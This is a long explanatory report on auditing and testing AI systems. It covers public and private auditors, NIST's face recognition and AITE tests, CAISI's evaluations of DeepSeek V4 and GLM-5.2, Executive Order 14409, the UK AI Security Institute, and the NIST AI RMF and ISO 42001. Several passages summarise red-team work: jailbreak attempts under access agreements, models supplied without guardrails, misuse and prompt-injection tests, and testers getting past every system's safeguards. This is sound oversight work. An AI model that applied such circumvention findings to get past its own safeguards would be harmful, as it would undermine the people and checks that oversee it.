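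These numbers are very rough. When a budget document didn't say how many people worked on audits, the researchers usually divided an office's staff evenly among its listed tasks. The nuclear figure also seems to be wrong, because 36 staff and a market of $0.36 billion would give 100 staff per billion dollars, but the study uses 67. A more basic problem is that revenue may have little to do with the number of audits, as the researchers acknowledge. If AI revenue quadrupled while the same few companies released the same number of models, the formula would still give four times as many auditors.

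As a check, the researchers asked specialists how many people each task would take. Eleven replied, from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits. The study's table lists four kinds of intensive model test that, in a high-risk scenario one to three years ahead, would each need 10 to 100 people for a month. That is 40 to 400 person-months per model. If a public body tested ten models a year (an invented number), it would need about 33 to 333 full-time staff for these tests. "Hundreds" is therefore plausible, but only toward the top of the range.

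A public body's role also affects which skills its staff need. More than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams are technical specialists, while a regulator that mostly supervises private auditors can rely more on generalists. Stein and colleagues still want AI institutes to do some audits themselves, partly to learn how. That experience could help with the problem raised by Hadfield's licensed verifiers, because officials who have run difficult tests should be better at spotting when a private auditor has run one badly.

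The division of labor could change over time. In fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medicine, regulators learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardized guidelines, and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. A public body might start by running most of the weapons tests itself and hand over the routine ones once different teams reliably get the same results.

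### What the nine cases can't show

The study records who conducts audits, but not whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume, based on earlier theory about mixed public and private governance, that audits work better when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks. They say that they establish no causal link. If governments often choose the wrong type of auditor, a rule based on their choices will repeat those mistakes.

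The study scores the potential for harm from securities ratings as low because the event it took from the risk register was a technical failure at a major retail bank. Yet failures by rating agencies contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. A reader could be misled by the scores into concluding that private raters were a good match for a low-risk job. The study's stand-in for medical software, an accident involving dangerous goods, is equally strange.

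Causation could also run the other way. Governments may classify information because they already regulate an industry closely, and heavy regulation may produce long standards. The study can't rule this out because it covers only nine cases and uses cutoffs between low, medium and high that the researchers call somewhat arbitrary.

The rule still has some support apart from the scores. Sensitive results are safer when fewer people see them, and the Gujarat experiment gives a reason to keep companies from choosing their auditors. But neither point shows that a government agency would run the weapons test well.

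### The choice in 2026

American proposals in 2026 have tended to assign the whole audit to one kind of auditor. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, argues that the government should require vetting before a company releases a frontier model. It compares direct vetting by NIST's AI center, then called CAISI, with vetting by licensed private auditors, the IVOs.

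Direct vetting keeps roles clear and makes it easier to access classified information. Sexton's first worry is speed, since developers release new frontier models every few months, while the FDA can take years to act. A month-long weapons test could fit between releases, but only if the staff were already in place, and Sexton considers the center's $15 million budget far too small.

Sexton also worries about political interference. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the safeguards and told administration officials who had played no part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. It did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable.

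This is a problem for the 2024 study's rule, which assigns critical tests to public bodies largely because companies neither choose nor pay those bodies. Stein and colleagues do mention politicization as an exception. For the most sensitive tests, the risk of political pressure strengthens the case for having a public body appoint outside experts, as under the clearinghouse.

IVOs would put some distance between politicians and the findings. But the IVOs would be paid by the AI companies and would find it harder to get classified information. Sexton also notes that neither of the two bills featuring IVOs in the summer of 2026 required anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. The 2024 grid has the same gap because it stops at the audit report and excludes enforcement.

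| | Direct vetting | Licensed private auditors | Split by task, as in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons test | NIST's AI center | IVO | Public body or experts it appoints |
| Review of risk paperwork | NIST's AI center | IVO | Private auditor under public oversight |
| Who pays | Congress | The AI company | Public budget and industry fees |
| Main source of pressure | The White House | The client | The White House on critical tests; clients on the rest, if they choose the auditor |
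| Who decides on release | NIST's AI center | Nobody has to beforehand; the commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Not assigned |

The split seems to use scarce experts and protect sensitive results better than either pure design. It does not remove the risk of interference in the most important tests. A government that adopted it would also have to say who makes the release decision and on what grounds.

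Even the private part of the split needs more public involvement than it has now. In September 2026 AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the complaint is fair. Under the accord as Desai describes it, a firm could help a company design its safety controls and then assess them. The UK government has also chosen to support a private market, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists quality, skills and access to information among the obstacles to that market.

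### Conditions for a useful assessment

Even a well-chosen auditor can end up examining the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. An earlier report for the same group, Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), gives conditions that help avoid this. An assessment should have a defined goal, independence and a level of detail that suit that goal, and an assessor who is open about goals and methods.

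The weapons test can meet the last condition only in part. A public body could publish what it tested for, who took part and its overall conclusion, but not the questions that worked. Outsiders would have to take more on trust, which would make political interference harder to detect.

It is also hard to set a defined goal when experts disagree about the risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on which AI risks are most important or how they might come about, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. By the 2024 study's reasoning, this uncertainty favors a larger public role, at least until evaluation methods are more settled.

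The study covers general-purpose models, not the products built on them, so it excludes ordinary systems such as the hiring model. Its steps would still favor private auditors for hiring tools, because there are many of them and testing them reveals few secrets. New York City took a similar approach in a 2021 law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The public body's most important job for a hiring model may therefore be at the first stage, where it can make sure the audit covers disability as well as age and includes the tools employers actually use.

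## What happens when government institutes test AI models themselves?

A public institute can test AI products without auditing them. NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades and has never passed or failed a product. Governments started testing frontier models much more recently. Those tests depend more on developers' goodwill, and the public sees fewer of the results.

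### Face recognition: sealed photos and no pass mark

NIST's face recognition program, long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, works roughly like this:

1. A vendor sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code.
2. NIST runs every vendor's program on its own computers, under one protocol and on the same government photographs. Vendors never receive these photos, so they can't train on them.
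3. NIST counts two kinds of error. A false match links photos of two different people, and a miss fails to link two photos of the same person.
4. NIST publishes the error rates under the vendors' names, so that anyone can rank the products. It sets no passing score.

The best-known result comes from a NIST report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of 8.5 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. As a made-up example, a program might wrongly match one pair of strangers in 100,000 in one group and one in 1,000 in another. In much of the data, the rates were highest for people from Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. The rate at which programs failed to match two photos of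 the same person varied much less.

The differences were not inherent in the technology. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate programs for searching a database showed no detectable gap. A buyer could therefore use the report to choose a better product.

US Customs and Border Protection used software from NEC, one of the vendors that did well in NIST's tests. But as of February 2020, NIST's result did not apply to the version in use at the border. An agency official told a House committee that month that the agency was still running an earlier version than the one NIST had tested, and planned to upgrade.

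Virginia's legislature added the pass mark that NIST had left out. Under a 2022 law, police there may use face recognition only if NIST has tested the algorithm and found at least 98% true positives on a relevant dataset. The law also requires "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups but gives no number. The 98% threshold limits missed matches, but the main problem in the 2019 report was false matches, which could lead police to the wrong person. A program can even raise its share of true positives by accepting weaker resemblances, which produces more false matches.

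### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same method to other kinds of AI. AITE also uses "blind" data, which developers can't see before or after the test. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, each of which gives a model an image with some text and scores its written answer.

| Test | What it is for | Trials | Score |
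|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Controlling tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error: the average squared distance from the right answer |
| Genome variants | Checking apparent differences between a person's DNA and a reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognizing emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost: misses and false alarms, weighted by how much each matters |

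Organizations can take part in two ways. A data provider gives NIST a private dataset and a task, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. Anyone who accepts the rules can enter, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. It posts every result with the name of the organization that submitted the model, so a company can't publish its result only if it does well.

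The program is still small. It began with three tests and results from a single model, according to a road map by NIST (2026). NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on other data, and add that a result is not an endorsement.

None of the three tests would help the supermarket chain that wants to buy a hiring model, but a future test could. An employment agency could give NIST 5,000 sealed pairs of job applications, and NIST could report the age gap for every model submitted. The vendor would neither pick the tester nor see the applications, which would avoid one weakness of an ordinary audit. However, a vendor that suspected its model had a gap of 2.3 points could choose not to submit it.

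### How CAISI gets access to frontier models

Staff at NIST's AI center, which was called CAISI until the fall of 2026, need to test a frontier model repeatedly, preferably before release and without some of the safeguards that customers face. They can't just wait for developers to submit one. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in 2024. On May 5, 2026, the center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

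A NIST presentation from March 2026 sets out what such agreements provide:

- "privileged access" to models both before and after release;
- a waiver of the developer's terms of service, so that staff may attempt jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards);
- confidential sharing of the results, which the developer can use to improve those safeguards.

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to supply models with limited or no guardrails. This matters because when a model refuses a task, such as writing an attack on a piece of software, the tester learns little about whether it could do it.

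For national security tests, the center leads a taskforce called TRAINS. Its members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments responsible for defense, energy and homeland security. They can supply expertise that a small center lacks.

Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to take part, but it leaves the public with little information. There have been exceptions, such as the joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model that the center, then the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published in December 2024. In the American part, o1 solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The center's detailed public reports in 2026 have been about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the center needs no agreement to test them.

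### Eight months behind?

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five areas. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

The center combined the nine benchmarks with a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

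p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The center then fits the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results, and converts ability into points. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

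The individual scores are less uniform. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
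| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, and its overall deficit comes mostly from the tests in the first three rows. This may mean that its developers trained it on material close to the public benchmarks. But those three tests are also harder for every model, and the mathematics tests are so easy for current models that they barely distinguish between them.

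The choice of benchmarks also has a large effect on the total. The center weighted the five areas equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning made up 40% of the total, even though each had only one benchmark for DeepSeek V4. The hacking score was estimated from a subset of the tasks. "Eight months" is a reasonable summary of these results, but an equally sensible set of tests could have given a noticeably different number.

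A second objection is that the center has an interest in the outcome because it advocates for American AI abroad. The White House's 2025 action plan also asked it to study Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. The center says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Both steps help, and outsiders can download the model and repeat the public tests, much as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. But they can't repeat PortBench, one of the tests that matter most to the result, because the center built it and keeps it private.

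The report was more favorable on cost. The center found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

### The GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is broader and came out about three weeks after the model's release on June 16. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had said GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, with standard errors of four or five points. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

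The center also tested whether people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. However, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through a planted email, document or calendar event.

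The center didn't test the models' safeguards under quite the same conditions. For the American models, it used the version that customers get, including any separate filters that the developer runs around the model. For GLM-5.2, it ran the downloaded model on its own servers, and it acknowledges that Z.ai's online service might give different results. This is a fair way to compare how easily someone could misuse each model, since a criminal could also download GLM-5.2 and strip out its safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of which developer trained its model more carefully.

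Small choices in the test setup can also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% higher with a prompt that Z.ai recommends than without it. An auditor would need to agree beforehand on a rule for whether the vendor may supply the prompt.

By the time this report came out, the center's right to publish was in doubt. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order. A letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) on June 30 raised the matter with two White House officials. The center still released its GLM-5.2 findings on July 17. It is unclear whether the pause had ended or never covered Chinese models. In November, ABC News wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research.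 The center continues to issue draft guidance on how to run evaluations.

### What the June 2026 order asks for

The new order was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns only what models can do in cybersecurity. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

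1. It asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark and a threshold for hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.
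3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model. The order gives no one the power to refuse.

NIST has a minor part in this. The lead agencies must consult its director, along with other officials, on the program as a whole, but the order does not list the director among those who advise the NSA on whether a model is covered.

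Formally, the order binds federal agencies, not developers. It explicitly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or clearance for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but is subtitled "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications".

Events soon supported the subtitle. Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 that the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Before the end of June, OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting new models to customers the administration had approved (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*), though the agencies hadn't yet finished the voluntary framework. A company that has just seen a rival lose its foreign customers overnight may not feel free to decline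 a request, even under a voluntary framework.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House said officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) then reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but doesn't require the framework itself to be secret. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. The government produced 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed very little of the framework.

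The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, which developers could train on and attackers could learn from, but these reasons don't explain why the rules are secret too. NIST's face recognition program hides its photographs but publishes its protocol, metrics and results. The government could keep the NSA's benchmark classified and still publish who may take part, what the 30 days are for and how it picks trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that none of this is public.

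The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps write the threshold and also decides which models cross it, with no outside check for mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict work for others, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but it seems worthwhile because errors in a secret test are otherwise hard to discover.

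### The UK's better-funded institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with more money. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The institute is part of the British government but isn't a regulator. It tests many frontier models before release, through voluntary arrangements with their developers. It also writes tools that other testers use, such as Inspect, the free evaluation software CAISI used for its DeepSeek tests.

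The institute publishes more about general trends than about individual models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. The success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, though the time needed rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. These figures are now a year old and understate what current models can do.

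This format protects developers' secrets while letting governments see whether risks are rising or falling. It is less useful to a customer choosing between two models, especially when the institute withholds the models' names.

The British institute can't require a developer to hand over a model or fix the problems it finds, and it can't stop a release. Reporting in September 2026 suggested that its access to models also depends on decisions in Washington. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to share their newest models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had confirmed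 the request to Kelly's publication. If the report is right, more money and staff would not have given the institute earlier access.

### From a test to an audit

An audit needs criteria that the parties know beforehand, access that the developer can't withdraw, a verdict, and some consequence if the verdict is bad. Each public program lacks at least two of these.

| Program | Criteria | Access | Verdict | Consequence |
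|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | Public protocol, no required score | Vendors volunteer | Published error rates | Only where a buyer or a law uses the results |
| AITE | Public test plans, no required score | Developers volunteer | Published scores | None so far |
| CAISSI's model evaluations | The center picks the benchmarks | By agreement, or by downloading open-weight models | Comparison with other models | None of its own |
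| Executive Order 14409 | Classified threshold | Voluntary on paper | Covered or not covered | A request for early access |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute picks the tests | Voluntary | Findings, with no pass or fail | The developer may fix the problem |

The order comes closest to a formal verdict, but "covered" only means that the model is good enough at hacking for the government to want to see it early, not that it failed. The review of a covered model could end without any public statement about whether its safeguards work.

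Virginia's law shows that someone else can later attach a verdict and a consequence to test results without giving NIST any new power. This works best if the test is public and stable. A state would struggle to write "at least 1,000 points" on CAISI's scale into law, because a model's score depends on which benchmarks and models the center includes. Buyers could act sooner than legislatures. According to NIST, the center has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. An agency could impose a consequence simply by refusing to buy a model with poor results.

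Access is harder to add from outside, but a state can secure it for products like the hiring model by making testing a condition of sale. The state could ban employers from using any hiring model that NIST hadn't tested on sealed applications, and set the permitted age gap at two points. NIST would run the same kind of test it runs on face recognition, and a vendor that didn't submit its model would lose its customers in that state. This would be less effective for a frontier model, because some of the risks arise while the developer is using the model internally, before it goes on sale.

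## What do NIST's AI standards ask for, and can an auditor check it?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) describes good risk management and leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. The two-point limit on the hiring model's age gap is an invented number, and the framework doesn't set one. An auditor can still use the AI RMF, but has to write most of the audit criteria first.

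### How the AI RMF is built

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", a company sets policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under "map", it works out what a system is for and whom it might harm. Under "measure", it tests for those harms, and under "manage", it decides what to do about the results. The functions contain 19 categories, which contain 72 subcategories of a sentence or two each. The category Measure 2, for instance, covers evaluating systems for trustworthiness, and its 13 subcategories include ones on security, privacy, and fairness and bias.

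Companies don't have to work through all 72 subcategories. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets companies select the categories and subcategories they want. The hiring model's vendor could skip fairness and still truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF, so the claim means little until the vendor lists the parts it has applied.

A profile, which is a version of the framework for one setting, can supply some of the missing detail. NIST gives a hiring profile as an example. A company can also write a current profile of what it does now and a target profile of what it wants to do, then compare them. An auditor could check the company's practice against its target, although the company chose the target. NIST prescribes no template for profiles.

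Even independent auditing is optional. Subcategory Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors", so a vendor can satisfy it with experts from another of its own teams.

A contract or law that refers to the framework should name the version, because the upcoming revision could drop whole categories, such as Govern 3 on workforce diversity.

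### "Should", "shall" and "are evaluated"

Standards that companies can be certified against use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If the standard reads "the vendor shall test the model for age bias before each release", an auditor who finds no test has found a failure to conform, which would not be true if the word were "should".

The AI RMF's subcategories mostly use neither word. They describe a finished state, as in Measure 2.11, where fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". Measure 2.11 doesn't specify who evaluates them, how, or what result would be good enough. A vendor that measured an age gap of nine points and recorded it would have done what the measure describes.

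Changing the verb to "shall" wouldn't fix this, because a criterion needs to be specific as well as binding. "The vendor shall evaluate fairness" is mandatory but almost as hard to audit, since two competent auditors could still disagree about whether a vendor had done it.

NIST had reasons to keep the framework vague. It has to work for both hiring software and systems that control a power grid, and a limit on score gaps would be meaningless for the second. NIST also acknowledges that experts haven't agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk. But it does write instructions for assessors in other fields. Ross and Pillitteri (2025) drafted one such NIST guide, *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, for checking its requirements for protecting sensitive government information. The AI RMF's companion, the Playbook, is instead a collection of voluntary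 suggestions. Others have tried to make the framework more concrete. For example, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy group EPIC, condenses the measure function into instructions for companies.

### Turning one subcategory into an audit criterion

Suppose an auditor wants to check the hiring model against Measure 2.11. With invented numbers, a usable criterion might look like this:

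- **Requirement:** Before each release, the vendor shall show that the average score gap between otherwise identical applicants aged 30 and 60 is at most two points.
- **Evidence:** The vendor hands over the exact version of the model it will sell, its list of identified risks and its own test records. The auditor keeps every score from the audit.
- **Sample:** The auditor takes 5,000 real applications to the supermarket chain and makes two copies of each, changing only the age and anything that reveals it, such as a graduation year.
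- **Decision rule:** The model passes if the auditor can be 95% confident that the true gap is below two points.

The decision rule is needed because a different 5,000 applications would give a slightly different gap. If *g* is the measured gap, *s* the standard deviation of the gaps between individual pairs, and *n* the number of pairs, the highest plausible gap is roughly

*g* + 1.645 × *s*/√*n*.

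Suppose the measured gap is 1.4 points and *s* is 12. With 5,000 pairs, the highest plausible gap is about 1.7 points, so the model passes. With 200 pairs, it is 2.8 points, so the model doesn't pass. The vendor would need about 1,100 pairs to pass.

An auditor could also choose the opposite rule and fail the model only when there is 95% certainty that the gap exceeds two points. A model with a measured gap of 2.3 points would then pass with 200 pairs, because the true gap might be as low as 0.9, but fail with 5,000. A vendor that suspects its model exceeds the limit would therefore prefer this rule and a small sample. Both rules are statistically defensible, and NIST's text doesn't specify which to use.

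The average can also hide a larger gap for one type of job. If half the applications are for warehouse jobs and half for checkout jobs, an average gap of 1.4 points could come from 0.4 points for warehouse jobs and 2.4 for checkout jobs. The auditor has to decide whether the limit applies to each type of job separately. Checking each type would require a larger sample.

| Choice | What the AI RMF provides | In the example |
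|---|---|---|
| Which bias to test for | Whatever the company identified under "map" | Age |
| Who tests | Internal experts, independent assessors or both | An outside firm |
| What to measure | No set metric | Average gap between matched applications |
| How much is acceptable | The company's own risk tolerance, within the law | Two points |
| Sample | Documented test sets and conditions similar to real use | 5,000 pairs based on the chain's applications |
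| Decision rule | None | 95% confidence that the gap is below two points |
| When to repeat | Regularly | Before each release |

The first row may be the most important. Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias "as identified in the map function", so a vendor that never listed age as a risk arguably has nothing to test. An auditor who starts from the vendor's list will miss any risk the vendor left out. Measure 1.1 also lets a company leave a risk unmeasured if it properly documents the omission.

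None of these choices is unusually difficult for a hiring model, but whoever makes them largely decides the audit's result. If a regulator leaves them to an auditor picked by the vendor, the vendor gains considerable influence over the pass mark.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that want a certificate usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements, worded with "shall", for how an organization runs its AI work. A company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, carry out internal audits, and have senior managers review how the management system is working. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out.

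An auditor can check these requirements. If the standard requires an impact assessment for the hiring model and the vendor can't produce one, the auditor records a nonconformity and the vendor has to correct it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

The certificate covers the vendor's management system, within the scope written on it, but not the hiring model itself. The vendor could decide that a five-point age gap is acceptable, document its reasons, monitor the gap faithfully and keep its certificate, as long as it also dealt properly with its legal obligations. A buyer should read the scope, because it might be limited to a different product line.

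ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know, to the general rules for firms that certify management systems. An accreditation body checks the certifier against 42006, and the certifier checks the vendor against 42001. Neither check requires an outsider to measure the age gap.

In the roughly 19 months between the two standards, certifiers could sell 42001 certificates but had to rely on the general rules and on drafts of the AI-specific ones. Despite NIST's crosswalk between the AI RMF and 42001, a 42001 certificate doesn't prove that a company follows the AI RMF.

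### NIST's newer guidance

Since 2023 NIST has written more specific documents, several of them about testing. Most are still drafts.

| Work | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Applying the AI RMF to generative models | Published July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second draft; comments closed March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | First draft; comments closed March 2026 |
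| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much a model helps people with a task | First draft; comments open until February 22, 2027 |
| Zero drafts | Testing AI systems; documenting datasets and models | Outlines released by March 2026 |
| Agent standards initiative | Security and identity of AI agents | Early consultation; no finished standard |

The generative AI profile came out in July 2024, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software architects. The profile adds suggested actions to the AI RMF's subcategories. One action, listed on the compliance site myctrl.tools, is to evaluate claims about a model's capabilities "using empirically validated methods". This gives an auditor a better question to ask than the original subcategory does, but the auditor still has to know which methods qualify.

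AI 800-1 is aimed at developers. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes it as best practices for managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. NIST released the second draft in January 2025 and seems not to have published a final version.

The draft of AI 800-2 is closer to what an auditor needs. It asks evaluators to define what they want to find out and then choose benchmarks that fit. It focuses on what models can do, so it is less useful for checking things like whether a model gives the same answer twice. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

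Some readers want to use AI 800-2 for more than research. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a small group called The Box Commons asked NIST to address evaluations done for certification, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results. Other governments' institutes already refer to the draft. For example, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) refers readers to it for advice on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The Singapore document excludes the interpretation of results, which an auditor would need to do to reach a verdict.

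AI 800-3 deals with the narrower problem of using a benchmark score to estimate how a model would do on similar questions, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, has only 198 questions. If these are a random sample of such questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so DeepSeek V4's 90% and Opus 4.6's 91% on CAISI's tests don't show which is better at science. NIST tried a statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also estimates how hard each question is. An auditor could use this kind of analysis in a decision rule, but someone else would still have to set the pass mark.

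Testing is also the subject of one of the zero drafts. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face asked NIST to distinguish one-off assessments from continuous ones and deal with contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. Both issues would affect an audit of the hiring model, since the vendor may retrain the model or even train it on the auditor's old test.

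NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. It has asked for information about agent security and circulated a concept paper on how to identify agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in a series of NIST blog posts on agents' identity and permissions, continued that work. This would be useful groundwork for an audit, because if ten agents share one login, an auditor may be unable to tell which of them deleted a file or who authorized the deletion.

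NIST has also proposed an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure, but has so far published only a concept note. The note is listed on NIST's AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which NIST renamed in 2026.

### Who writes the standards, and how long it takes

Congress ordered the AI RMF in January 2021, and NIST published it in January 2023 after a formal request for information, a concept paper, three workshops and two drafts. Anyone could comment. NIST still takes public comments, and a coalition of civil rights groups submitted its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

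An international standard typically takes about three years to develop. SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, handles most AI standards. Someone proposes a project, national members vote on whether to start it, and experts write a draft. The members then comment and vote on successive versions until enough of them agree. Experts join through their national standards bodies and usually need an employer willing to pay for years of meetings. A large software company can afford this more easily than a group representing older job applicants.

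Even when anyone can take part in standards work, it is hard to involve the right people. At a conference in May 2026, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said discussions often focused so heavily on technical processes that other professionals couldn't see where their work fitted in, according to GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). At the same event, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards policy work, said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems, which include the hiring model. A test standard for today's agents would take three years to produce, and developers will have replaced those agents several times by then.

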